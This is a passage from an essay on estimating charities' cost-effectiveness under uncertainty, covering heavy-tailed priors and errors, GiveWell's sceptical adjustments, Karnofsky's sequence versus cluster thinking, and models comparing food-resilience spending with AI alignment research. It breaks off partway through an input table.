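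Shulman thought his doomsday argument still worked against a lognormal prior, though less strongly. Suppose a $100 million programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives. It would save an average of 100 lives per dollar, 500,000 times as many as a charity that saves a life for $5,000. Under the invented donor's prior, the chance of a programme this good is about one in 170 million. If 10³⁰ people will live instead, the chance falls to one in 10⁸⁶, and no evidence a person could gather would outweigh that.

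A power-law prior has a heavier tail, which removes this problem. The probability of exceeding a given value falls by a fixed factor each time the value grows tenfold. If that factor is ten, a programme has a one in 500,000 chance of being at least 500,000 times as good as the minimum, and good evidence could overcome those odds. But the mean of this prior is infinite, so a donor maximising expected value would assign infinite value to a programme nobody had examined.

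Shulman argued that a reasonable prior has fat tails. One approach gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world where an action has a gigantic payoff takes hardly more words to describe than one where the payoff is small. On this view, Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging avoids the problem only by assuming a prior with thin tails. Karnofsky replied that this was a substantive disagreement about what the prior should look like, and that his analysis still showed how people's answers to the mugging depended on their prior. He also denied that his approach disregarded extraordinary claims, since it required extraordinary evidence for them.

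Ord pointed out that a lognormal curve also fails at both ends for ordinary health programmes. Some do harm, which the curve cannot represent, and some save more money than they cost, so their good per dollar has no upper limit. The failure to represent harm may matter more outside health. Of about 370 American social programmes whose costs and benefits the Washington State Institute for Public Policy has compared, 19 percent made people worse off.

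### Heavy tails in the errors

The tails of the errors matter as much as those of the prior. When an estimate is extremely high, either the programme is extremely good or the error is extremely large, and the quantity with the heavier tail is usually responsible. The table shows the corrected value of a large claim for different shapes of prior and error, with the prior centred on zero and both scales set to 1. The power law in the table is the Cauchy curve, under which values ten times as large are about ten times as rare.

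| Prior | Error | Corrected value of a claim of 10 | Corrected value of a claim of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 | 50 |
| Normal | Exponential tails | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | Power law | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Power law | Normal | 9.8 | 99.98 |
| Power law | Power law | 5 | 50 |

The average in the last row doesn't show that the programme's value is probably either about as high as claimed or close to zero, with equal chances of each.

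Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved general results of this kind. They treat an estimate as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and study how the average true value of the chosen programmes changes as the donor raises the bar. If the error's tail is heavier than exponential, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true values, the average eventually falls back to that of all programmes, so selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is thin enough, the average keeps rising for as long as better programmes exist. One reader of GiveWell's policy on uncertainty relied on the favourable case, arguing that the best programmes are so much better than the rest that only a huge error could place a bad one among them, and that GiveWell's errors are too small for that.

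Eric Neyman reached the unfavourable case with normal errors alone, by supposing that the donor does not know how noisy each estimate is. In his example, a government agency tests 2,000 health measures in randomised trials. The measures' true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials have noise of 1, so the agency should halve their results, and half have noise of 3, so it should divide their results by ten. Nearly all the highest results come from the noisy trials, but if the agency corrected the results this way and chose the ten best measures, all ten would almost certainly come from the precise trials.

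Neyman then removed the labels, so that the agency could not tell which trials were noisy. A very high result became evidence that the trial was noisy. The corrected value rose to about 0.64 for a result of 2.5, fell to about 0.52 for a result of 4.5, and passed 0.64 again only for results above 6. When Neyman assumed instead that the noise came from a lognormal distribution, the corrected value peaked at 0.57 for a result of 2.8 and kept falling as results increased, so the agency could not conclude from any result that a measure was in the top quarter.

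Karnofsky derived a similar falling curve by assuming that the error grows with the size of the claim. Neyman's version does not need that assumption because it follows from not knowing how good the evidence is, which is usual for estimates of good per dollar.

The same reasoning applies to spreadsheets. Suppose the donor has the same prior, and an analyst's estimates usually have noise of half an order of magnitude. One estimate in twenty contains a serious blunder that raises the noise to two orders of magnitude, and the donor cannot tell which estimates are affected.

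| Claim (benchmark = 1) | Chance of a blunder, given the claim | Typical corrected value (averaged in logarithms) | Average corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 32 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 78 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 24 | 682 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 12 | 431 |

Judged by the typical value, a claim of 10,000 is worth less than a claim of 100. The average is less sensitive to large claims, but it also falls once the claim is large enough. A blunder rate of one in twenty may even be too low, since Nick Beckstead guessed that there was a 30 percent chance of a tenfold mistake in a highly rated figure from *Disease Control Priorities*.

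### How much programmes differ

If researchers could measure how much programmes really differ, donors would have a firmer basis for their priors. The datasets that 80,000 Hours collected show spreads of roughly half an order to one order of magnitude:

| Dataset | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Top 2.5 percent ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, *Disease Control Priorities*, second edition (2006) | 0.96 | 11 |
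| Same, third edition (2017) | 0.73 | 10 |
| World Health Organization's cost-effectiveness figures, by added cost | 1.03 | 16 |
| British public health | 1.13 | 15 |
| American social programmes that did good | 0.7 | 16 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 0.6 | 8 |

Giving What We Can describes the 2006 figures as lognormal. This is a fair approximation, but the upper tail seems thinner than a lognormal's. A lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.96 would have a mean about 11 times its median, but in the data the mean is less than 5 times the median. With only 107 programmes, though, a few missing extreme values could explain the gap.

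These spreads come from estimates, so they include noise as well as real differences. If the errors in the 2006 figures had a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the true values would be about 0.82. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.8, it would be only 0.53. 80,000 Hours also repeated a method by Greg Lewis, which reduces the top estimates according to the correlation between estimates and true values. Lewis found that the best programmes were about half as good as they looked if the correlation was 0.9, and about 50 times worse than they looked if it was 0.5.

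Later estimates for bed nets provide a check on the original figures. The 2006 figures implied 90 years of healthy life per $1,000 for nets, and GiveWell's 2022 estimates implied about 6, a fifteenfold drop. 80,000 Hours attributes some of this to donors having already funded the best opportunities, and most of it to errors in the original figure. Deworming started at 333 years per $1,000, and GiveWell rated it about the same as nets in 2022, which suggests a drop of more than fiftyfold, although 80,000 Hours puts it at about tenfold. GiveWell's remaining case for deworming also depends mostly on higher incomes in adulthood, which the original figure did not count.

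Other considerations suggest that the real spread is wider than the data show. Researchers usually test programmes that already look promising, and datasets leave out research and political advocacy, which may include some of the best opportunities. Location matters too. The same net does far more good in Burkina Faso than in India, because malaria's death rate is about 50 times as high there. Given all this, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5 percent of measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the average one, and that including programmes nobody can measure would widen the spread by a further factor of 2 to 10. Experts on global poverty gave higher figures in a survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, with a median answer that the best charity is 100 times as cost-effective as the average, though some may have taken "average" to mean the median.

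The invented donor's standard deviation of one order of magnitude is near the top of the measured range. If the donor keeps the median at the benchmark and changes only the width of the prior, the posterior means are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Alignment | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.73 (third edition) | 8 | 16 |
| 0.96 (second edition) | 27 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 550 | 39 |

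The two programmes are equal at about 0.94. A donor would fund either alignment or resilience depending on which edition of the same reference book they used. The data therefore rule out some priors but cannot settle the choice. They also concern health and social policy rather than catastrophes.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that indirect effects make astronomical differences between charities unlikely. A health programme also changes a country's economy, its politics and the number of people who go on to work on other problems. If a dollar spent on health did even a ten-thousandth as much for humanity's survival as a dollar spent directly on survival, the direct programme could be at most 10,000 times as good. Shulman made the same point about vaccination, which he thought might be a billion times less effective than focused work on extinction risk, but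 probably not 10²⁰ times less.

This is a good argument against the most extreme ratios, but it does not rule out very large ones. Indirect effects can also be harmful, for instance if economic growth speeds up dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours notes that large harmful side effects could reverse a ranking. For the invented donor, a limit on how much programmes can differ would favour resilience, because the alignment programme's lead depends on values above 1,000.

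### Whether a precise prior is any better than a guess

Christian Smith, who spent two and a half years at GiveWell and was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses, doubts that Bayesian adjustment makes sense here. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts the optimizer's curse and thinks it should worry donors a great deal. But he calls the usual remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has.

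Smith thinks Bayesian adjustment may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and accurate measurements of how the same projects turned out. Most philanthropic programmes lack such measurements, and many of the causes in question are new. Donors then rely on what he calls hazy probabilities. Asked for the chance that an all-powerful god exists, one atheist might say 10 percent and another 0.001 percent, and neither could explain why their number wasn't half as large. When Smith tries to estimate the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000. Two people who use such numbers in a calculation can get answers that differ by orders of magnitude, and both will look well founded because they were calculated.

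He also rejects the common fallback of giving every possibility the same probability. It works for someone who knows that a friend is at a café one block away but has forgotten in which direction. But it is dangerous when someone could ask an expert and instead guesses whether tripling the dose of a vitamin will more than triple its benefit or less than triple it.

Smith agrees with much of Karnofsky's advice, but not with calling it Bayesian. If Karnofsky's intuition were a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation, even if he couldn't justify it well. Karnofsky says this can rarely be done reasonably, so Smith suspects the intuition isn't a probability distribution at all, and that the method is ordinary critical thinking described in mathematical terms.

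Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Smith was writing, had argued instead that people facing any kind of uncertainty eventually have to turn it into a degree of belief to act. Smith answers that he can decide how to act without using probabilities.

Both points are partly right. People do make reasonable choices without calculating, and a precise-looking prior adds no knowledge. But a donor cannot avoid choosing a prior by ranking the raw estimates, because that gives the same order as an extremely wide prior, which is itself a strong and implausible assumption. A donor can also try a range of priors and find where the ranking changes, as it does at 0.94 in the invented example. This shows how the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice, though Smith could fairly reply that the noise figures behind the 0.94 are just as uncertain.

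His suggestions include choosing programmes whose results donors can see within a few years, learning much more about a subject before estimating anything, and preparing society for problems that nobody can predict. The last resembles the case for resilience spending, which also doesn't require knowing which catastrophe is coming.

### What GiveWell does

GiveWell has a general prior that a charity falls far short of what it promises donors, and expects strong evidence before believing otherwise. It thinks many others start from the opposite assumption.

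Critics have urged GiveWell to go further and model uncertainty explicitly, for example with Monte Carlo simulations. GiveWell largely declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, saying that it already mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting the main inputs sceptically instead of taking the data at face value. It admits that it has not always done so, and plans to make these adjustments more consistently and to check more routinely how much its results depend on each input. It would rather take more account of evidence from outside the model than build a more complicated one, and it says it doesn't know whether its adjustments are correct.

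Deworming is an example of such an adjustment. The case for it depends on follow-ups to a single study in Kenya, which found large income gains years after children were treated. Smith lists several reasons to doubt this result. Children in the study had far more worms than most children have today, the researchers used an unusual method of randomisation, and no health improvement they recorded could easily explain such large gains. GiveWell has responded by counting only about 13 percent of the measured effect. If its prior were a normal curve centred on no effect, this would be the right share to count when the standard deviation of the study's noise is about 2.6 times that of the prior.

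GiveWell takes off a further 10 percent in case the benefit fades over time, and acknowledges that this figure depends on its prior about whether such effects fade. SoGive, another charity evaluator, worked out its own discount in *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment*, using evidence on weight gain, schooling and cognition as well as earnings. When GiveWell made robustness a requirement for its list of top charities in 2022, it removed the deworming charities, though it could still give them grants.

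Adjusting each input separately can be enough if the adjustments are right and the errors in different inputs are independent, because the mean of a product is then the product of the means. The method fails if analysts discount the study results but not their own guesses about other inputs.

*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applies a formal prior to GiveWell's top charities. It concludes that a low prior could mean less money for New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families small sums to have their children vaccinated. The essay uses normal distributions for convenience and acknowledges that they are probably unsuitable. GiveWell's published figures already include its own sceptical adjustments, so a second correction may count part of the prior twice. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell, quoted in the essay, said that a more complicated approach might be worthwhile if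 uncertainty turned out to have a large enough effect on the value of GiveWell's grants.

GiveWell has also begun checking how its grants turned out. In its June webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff discussed a programme that did about twice as much good per dollar as they had expected. Alex Cohen of GiveWell concluded that its estimates are "pretty noisy", and mentioned a programme estimated at 8 times the benchmark when GiveWell's minimum is 10. If errors of a factor of two are typical, and nothing else is known about the programme, it has a better than one-in-three chance of truly exceeding the minimum. One programme doing better than expected doesn't show that GiveWell's discounts are too large. To learn whether they are, GiveWell would need to check many grants, including ones it had no particular reason to expect good news about.

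## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A donor who cannot justify a prior, or say how noisy an estimate is, can still limit how much any uncertain calculation affects the decision. Karnofsky set out this approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which compares two ways of choosing between options.

Sequence thinking means deciding by a single model. A donor breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts the conclusion that the guesses imply. For example, a donor might multiply the inputs of a cost-effectiveness estimate for each programme and fund the one with the highest result.

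Cluster thinking means considering a decision from several perspectives, noting which option each one favours, and combining these verdicts while limiting the weight of any uncertain one. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a rough rule, such as "plans like this have usually gone badly". A couple buying a house might consider the surveyor's report, the length of the commute and the neighbours. If a spreadsheet showed the house tripling in value, but only because of a guess about a new railway station, they would probably not base their decision on that alone.

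Few organisations use either method in pure form. Karnofsky's closest real example of sequence thinking was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks policies by benefit-cost ratio. Ben Todd, a reader, replied that a panel of economists sets the final ranking by judgement and often departs from the ratios.

The maximum weight a perspective can get depends on its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to hold up given more information and a better model. A precise conclusion isn't necessarily robust. The claim that "research today raises the chance of space colonisation by 0.0014 percent" might change completely after an afternoon's reading, while the vaguer claim that "vaccines prevent many deaths" is robust.

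Karnofsky often adds a rule he calls regression to normality, under which an argument for a stranger action must be more robust before he takes it seriously. One way to apply the rule is to treat "conventional wisdom is right" as one more perspective. A cluster thinker could leave the rule out.

### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and a charity that does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then discounts both estimates:

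| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate may be too optimistic | 50% | 95% |
| The organisation may be less competent than it seems | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer vaccination | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination charity have a better track record | none | 95% |
| Share of the estimate that remains | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

The discounts cut the space estimate 2,000 times as much as the vaccination estimate. Despite this apparent caution, the space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. An estimate that counts all the people who might one day live on other planets can easily be that high. Karnofsky uses letters rather than numbers for the original estimates. If the space estimate was, for example, a million times the vaccination estimate, the space charity would still look 500 times as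 good after the discounts.

A cluster thinker can use the same facts and choose vaccination. The next table shows the factor by which each pair of discounts favours one charity, along with invented weights. The calculation gets a weight of 1 because it is so uncertain, and the other perspectives get 2 each.

| Perspective | Verdict | Factor in that charity's favour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation of lives saved per dollar | Space research | 100,000 | 1 |
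| Quality of the organisation | Vaccination | 2 | 2 |
| Expert opinion | Vaccination | 5 | 2 |
| Track record of similar charities | Vaccination | 20 | 2 |

The sequence thinker divides 100,000 by the product of the other three factors and gets 500 in favour of space research. The cluster thinker adds up the weights and gets 6 to 1 in favour of vaccination. If astronomers found that space could hold a million times as many people, the sequence thinker's 500 would become 500 million, but the cluster thinker would still get 6 to 1.

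Both donors calculated expected values and considered the experts and the track record. They disagree because the sequence thinker discounts the estimate by fixed percentages, so a large enough estimate can still decide the outcome, whereas the cluster thinker limits in advance how much weight such an uncertain estimate can have. The methods agree when the calculation is robust, because then it deserves more weight than the rough perspectives.

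### How a limit differs from shrinkage

Bayesian adjustment also reduces the influence of noisy estimates, but the size of an estimate still affects the result. In the invented example, raising the alignment estimate from 1,000 to a million while keeping its noise the same raised the posterior mean from 33 to about 132. A cluster thinker would record that the estimate favors alignment in both cases and give that conclusion the same weight.

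Cluster thinking also doesn't have to produce an estimate. The donor above chose vaccination without deciding how likely space colonisation is or how many lives it would be worth, and the choice is compatible with many different beliefs about both. This makes the method easy to use where nobody can defend a number. But because it doesn't estimate how much good to expect, it can't correct the overstatement that the optimizer's curse produces. It can only make a very noisy estimate less likely to decide the choice.

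GiveWell has used a different kind of limit, a cap on the size of an estimate. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions* describes its analysis of a Kenyan programme that provides chlorine at water sources. Direct evidence suggested that the programme cut mortality by 6.1 percent, but GiveWell judged anything above 5.6 percent implausible, so it used 5.6 percent. The essay compares this cap with a weighted average of direct evidence, from which it estimates a reduction of about 8 percent, and indirect evidence, which suggested 3.5 percent. The direct evidence was noisier and got only a quarter of the weight, so the average was 4.6 percent.

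If the direct evidence had suggested 16 percent with the same noise, the weighted average would have risen to about 6.6 percent, while GiveWell's figure would have stayed at 5.6 percent. If the evidence had suggested 5.5 percent, the limit would have changed nothing, even though an estimate just under the limit can be inflated too. A limit therefore protects mainly against extreme errors.

### Why limit an uncertain argument

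Karnofsky argues that one missing or badly estimated factor can ruin a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten conditions that must all hold for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to be worthwhile, and put each at 50 to 80 percent. Multiplying these gives a chance between 0.1 and 11 percent. If one condition really has a chance of one in 100,000, the result is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky thinks such mistakes generally make unusual actions look better than they are, because people tend to overlook ways a plan can fail.

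This is a good reason to distrust the chain's result, but a sequence thinker can allow for it. If there is a 90 percent chance that the space charity's chain contains a fatal flaw and its research achieves nothing, its advantage over vaccination falls from 500 times to 50 times. The donor would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure of a fatal flaw to prefer vaccination. Karnofsky would answer that the 90 percent is itself a guess, made by the same person who overlooked the flaw. A model can also err in the other direction by leaving out a way for a plan to succeed, just as Bates's critics thought that his chain left out routes to an AI catastrophe.

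Karnofsky next argues that successful forecasters combine several models and avoid letting any one dominate. He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who distinguishes "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one. He says that if one component of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the likely reason would be a coding error.

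But that evidence is about combining predictions, and cluster thinking combines decisions. A critic made this point in a later online discussion, and added that a donor who averages several models and then maximises expected value will still follow the most extreme one. Suppose that nine models put a programme at a tenth of the benchmark charity's value and a tenth model puts it at a million times that value. The average is about 100,000 times the benchmark. An election forecast is a probability between 0 and 100 percent, so one model in ten can move the average by at most ten percentage points. To stop the extreme model from dominating, the donor has to take the median or drop outliers, and Karnofsky notes that dropping outliers is a common adjustment. Forecasters can also check these choices against results. But analysts who build causal models often have data for the parts of a model and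 none for the whole, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out under GiveWell's post.

Karnofsky also gives the example of a drunk person who has calculated that jumping from a height has a high expected value. That person should notice that their judgement is impaired and avoid anything unusual, whatever the calculation shows. Discounting the result by some percentage does not help, because the drunk person would be choosing the percentage. An absolute limit works better, since they cannot argue their way around it. He applies the same reasoning to political fanatics who justified terrible acts by the enormous good they expected to follow, and concludes that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be.

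The analogy is convincing for harmful or irreversible acts. It is weaker for most grants, since a donor who funds a strange but harmless research project risks only the money and whatever else it could have bought. It also depends on there being a safe, normal option to return to, and a field as new as AI alignment may have little established practice.

The last of these arguments is about considerations that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky expects most of a donation's effects to come from factors missing from the donor's model. He thinks that expert opinion often predicts which way the missing arguments will point, and that following common-sense morality tends to have good effects that nobody foresaw. He compares an amateur donor to an amateur stock trader, who should assume that a clever reason to buy a share is worth nothing because professionals have already considered it.

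How far this holds depends on what the experts have studied. An expert who has spent twenty years on vaccines has probably met most of the problems that an outsider would miss, but may have a low opinion of space research because they have never thought about it. The comparison with shares is also imperfect, because traders lose money when they are wrong, while donors who choose badly may never find out. GiveWell itself started from the belief that other donors had missed something important.

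Karnofsky gives a further reason to favour cluster thinking, though he expects it to persuade few people. Sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and then argue about the inputs that matter most, which are often the ones nobody can learn more about, such as the value of space colonisation. Cluster thinkers see most decisions as close, so they have reason to keep investigating, and anyone trying to convince them must strengthen their evidence. However, a chain of factors shows which input matters most, and Bates used one to identify the most informative question about AI risk.

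### The formal note

Karnofsky published the post with a technical note, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, which tries to show why an ideal reasoner would limit the influence of uncertain arguments. The note treats each way of looking at a decision as a model that gives an expected value. A model's uncertainty is the standard deviation of how much that value would change if the model were smarter and better informed. The note uses the shrinkage formula to combine the models, with the prior as one of them. It assumes that improving a model is as likely to raise its value as to lower it, that the possible changes are normally distributed, and that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Colin Rust, a reader, pointed out that the same weights give the combination with the lowest variance even without normal distributions, as long as the errors are uncorrelated and have finite variances. He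 also supplied a version for correlated models.

As with Pascal's mugging, the formula limits extreme claims only if uncertainty grows with the claim. Karnofsky thinks this assumption fits cases like the following. Someone says that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ future lives. The donor doesn't feel confident enough to put the chance below one in a million, so they calculate an expected value of at least 10⁴⁴ lives and conclude that the donation must be overwhelmingly good. The donor has gone from not knowing what probability to assign to being nearly certain what to do. In the note's terms, the donor's calculation spreads its probability over everything from nearly 0 to 10⁴⁹ lives, so it should hardly change an estimate based on past experience.

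Nick Beckstead tested the formula with two models, one giving a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other giving 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The combined value is about 1,089. He thought this was wrong because the second model implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He would have expected Karnofsky to weight each model's value by the probability that the model is correct, which gives 5,500 if the two are equally likely. Karnofsky defended 1,089 because the first model's standard deviation is a tenth of the second's. Cotton-Barratt's reading, that one of the models is probably badly wrong because they are about 90 standard deviations apart, seems better than either calculation. The donor should find out which one is wrong before combining them.

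Cotton-Barratt also noticed that medians in the note's worked example were mislabeled as expected values. Karnofsky then published the means, which support his main point. Making one model much more optimistic and much more uncertain changed the combined median from 961 to 896 and the combined mean from 5,289 to 5,310. In a variant with a more robust model, the combined median rose to 6,569 and the combined mean to 11,674.

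Another of Cotton-Barratt's criticisms, which is harder to answer, is that the worked example combined models by taking the geometric mean of their probability curves. Under that rule, adding an almost flat curve, which carries practically no information, is roughly the same as taking the square root of the other curve. This fattens its tail and can raise the mean without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped with the note, agreed. He said the claim that very uncertain models have almost no effect held for an earlier method, which multiplied the curves together, and that they had forgotten to revise it. Karnofsky said the note was meant to show how he thinks and was poorly suited to making real decisions.

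### Differences of scale

Robert Wiblin, a reader who preferred more sequence thinking, imagined a cluster thinker who believes that the solar system is all there is. This person gives a space charity the maximum 5 out of 5 for possible impact but ranks it below a charity that helps people now overall. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The space charity's possible impact is now about 10²² times as large, but its score can't go any higher, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin found this peculiar. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner could respond in the same way.

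Whether that is right depends on what the donor is uncertain about. If the donor doubts that the charity can affect space colonisation at all, learning that space is bigger doesn't resolve that doubt. But if the donor has good reason to think the charity has a small, known chance of success, the discovery greatly increases the value of that chance, and a method that ignores the discovery is wrong.

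Wiblin also suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come where the stakes are highest. Suppose a donor faces ten choices, nine of which matter by 1 unit and one by 1,000. A method that gets only the nine small choices right gains 9 units, while a method that gets only the large one right gains 1,000. This is a strong objection if the large choice really matters by 1,000 units. If that figure is only an estimate, and fewer than about one in a hundred such estimates are correct, the first method does better on average. Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking improves the typical result at the expense of the average, because he thinks sequence thinking often leads to clearly irrational choices.

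Beckstead worried that weighting arguments by certainty alone would let several trivial reasons outweigh a serious one. For example, refusing to do something might be odd, rude and against company policy, while doing it might cause a nuclear meltdown. He also feared that a well-run, transparent opera charity could beat an average vaccination charity by scoring well on everything except what it achieves. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits how much weight an argument can have but doesn't determine its actual weight. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if it concerns something important, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly.

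Under this version, a perspective's weight is the advantage it implies or the limit its robustness allows, whichever is smaller. In the space example, the organisation, the experts and the track record together favour vaccination by a factor of 200, so vaccination wins if the donor limits the calculation to a factor of 100 but loses if the limit is 1,000. The answer to Beckstead is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend on a limit that the donor can justify no better than a prior.

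Carl Shulman offered another way to deal with extreme ratios. He thought they often arise because analysts look for the largest possible gains from only one of the two causes, for instance by counting future generations for space research but not for health. He expected that if analysts made the most ambitious case for both, the results would differ by much less than ten orders of magnitude, and analysts could then use more specific evidence to choose between the causes. Karnofsky agreed this would help, but thought guesses about indirect effects could still outweigh everything else.

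### Counting and checking the perspectives

A cluster thinker's result also depends on how they divide the evidence. In the table above, experts may prefer the vaccination charity because of its track record, and its organisation may look better for the same reason. If these count as one perspective, vaccination gets 2 instead of 6. An advocate of space research could also split the calculation into three verdicts: that more lives are at stake, that few others fund the work, and that space research still wins after the discounts. Space research would then win by 3 to 2 on the same evidence.

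Cotton-Barratt raised the same problem with the formal note. An analyst who has models A and B, and then notices a slight variation on A, has gained very little information, but counting the variation as a third model can change the answer considerably. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution was to keep track of how much the models depend on each other. Rust's version of the formula does this if the correlations are known, but people can only estimate them for perspectives such as expert opinion and track record.

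Keeping a written list of considerations reduces double-counting. *tlevin's quick takes* describes putting every consideration in a decision into one spreadsheet, with a score for each. When someone offered an opinion, tlevin checked whether the argument was already there. Sometimes a persuasive conversation raised a score from 4 to 5, and sometimes tlevin recognised the argument and changed nothing. This still required judging which arguments were the same.

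A list also makes the weights easier to check, which partly answers another objection. Karnofsky had suggested that a thoughtful person who gives one weak reason for a view may be drawing on many perspectives that are hard to put into words. Helen Toner, a reader, replied that this looks much like rationalisation, where someone whose argument fails produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes each for the other, and said he gives such views an intermediate weight until he knows more.

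Beckstead was at least as worried about rationalising his own views. A person with ten arguments can lose one and feel reassured by the other nine, and few critics have the patience to refute several at once. His remedy was to re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fails badly. Sequence thinkers can rationalise too, by choosing guesses that give the result they want. But they write their guesses down, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. A cluster thinker who wants the same scrutiny should write down the weight of each argument before adding them up.

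### Normality and the status quo

Requiring better evidence for a strange conclusion than for a familiar one favors existing habits, whether or not they are good. Someone who followed this rule in a society that accepted slavery would have needed an unusually robust argument to oppose it. Karnofsky concedes that the rule can encourage people to conform to seriously mistaken beliefs, and he thinks most people in the world defer far too much to what is normal. But he thinks people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, defer to it too little.

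His own record partly supports the objection. He says he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, the gains from letting workers move between countries, and some researchers' views on which global catastrophes are most worrying. In each case, he had underestimated how much work had gone into the argument.

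These cases also show how an unusual idea can overcome the rule. Karnofsky took the case for aid to poor countries more seriously once he learned that people he respected agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost per life saved were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox. Together these facts made the conclusion more robust, though none answered a specific objection. The rule disadvantages new ideas most, because they have little of this supporting evidence yet.

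### What sequence thinking is good for

Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs cluster thinking. Someone who follows a chain of reasoning without stopping to ask whether the conclusion is normal can reach ideas that others would have rejected early on. Other people can criticise each step, whereas rules of thumb from personal experience are hard to explain. People who reason this way often ask naive questions at first, but he finds they eventually understand a subject more deeply. He thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures have probably been more useful for making staff examine their views than for ranking the top charities.

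Karnofsky therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice. He makes an exception for promising new ideas, which he thinks are usually wrong in their current form but often contain something important. Betting on one can be worthwhile if the bet helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't crowd out better bets. GiveWell's first recommendations, in 2006 and 2007, relied on figures for the cost of saving a life that were too optimistic. Karnofsky thinks following the recommendations was still worthwhile, because it brought attention to an organisation that was quickly improving. A large funder can make several such bets at once, even if their assumptions contradict each other.

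### An argument about AI policy

In a more recent online post, tlevin described a disagreement with people at an effective altruism conference. When someone proposed a policy or technical advance, others often asked whether it would matter unless the field also achieved something harder. tlevin answered that the harder thing might well never happen but that the advance could still matter a great deal, and saw this as a difference between cluster thinking and sequence thinking.

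A critic replied that tlevin had simply identified another way for the advance to do good, which a sequence thinker could add to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance of achieving the harder thing, in which case the advance is certain to matter. A model that treats the harder thing as essential gives the advance a 10 percent chance of mattering. If the advance also has a 20 percent chance of mattering when the harder thing fails, the total is 10 percent plus 20 percent of the remaining 90, or 28 percent. Adding this second path nearly triples the value of the advance, with no need to weigh separate perspectives.

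A defender of tlevin's view accepted that sequence thinkers could do this, but thought that in practice they tend to build models with too few causal links and wrongly conclude that some steps are essential. The critic replied that leaving out a known mechanism has nothing to do with Karnofsky's definitions, since a cluster thinker must also notice the mechanism before giving it any weight. The critic also doubted anyone had evidence that sequence thinkers make this mistake more often.

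The critic is right about the definitions, but people who build chains may or may not overlook more routes to success in practice than people who weigh perspectives. Researchers could test this by asking both groups to evaluate the same past policies using only what was known at the time, then comparing their answers with what happened.

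## Published models comparing resilience spending with alignment research

Denkenberger and colleagues have compared resilience spending with alignment research using inputs from the literature, surveys and their own judgement. Their 2022 paper covers resilient foods, and their 2021 paper covers the loss of electricity and industry. In both, they measure a programme by the share of humanity's long-term potential preserved per dollar. Their category for alignment research is AGI safety. Three of the four authors are associated with ALLFED, which stands to gain if funders accept the conclusion, and two have also published on AGI safety.

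### The food half of the 2022 model

The model has two halves, which it treats as independent. The food half uses this calculation:

potential saved per dollar = (yearly chance of catastrophe × years the preparation stays useful × potential lost × share of the loss averted) ÷ cost

The authors do the calculation once for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia and again for smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10 percent, such as a regional nuclear war or harvests failing on several continents at once. They then add the two results. The cost covers planning, research and pilot projects for resilient foods such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from gas-eating bacteria. It leaves out the cost of making the food after a catastrophe, because the authors expect people to spend less on these foods than they would on scarce stored food.

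The model has two versions. In the survey version, the estimates of the potential lost and the share averted come from the eight answers to the authors' survey of researchers. Denkenberger chose the other inputs. In the expert version, Sandberg chose the inputs. The table gives the inputs' 90 percent ranges.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparation | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
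| Years the preparation stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
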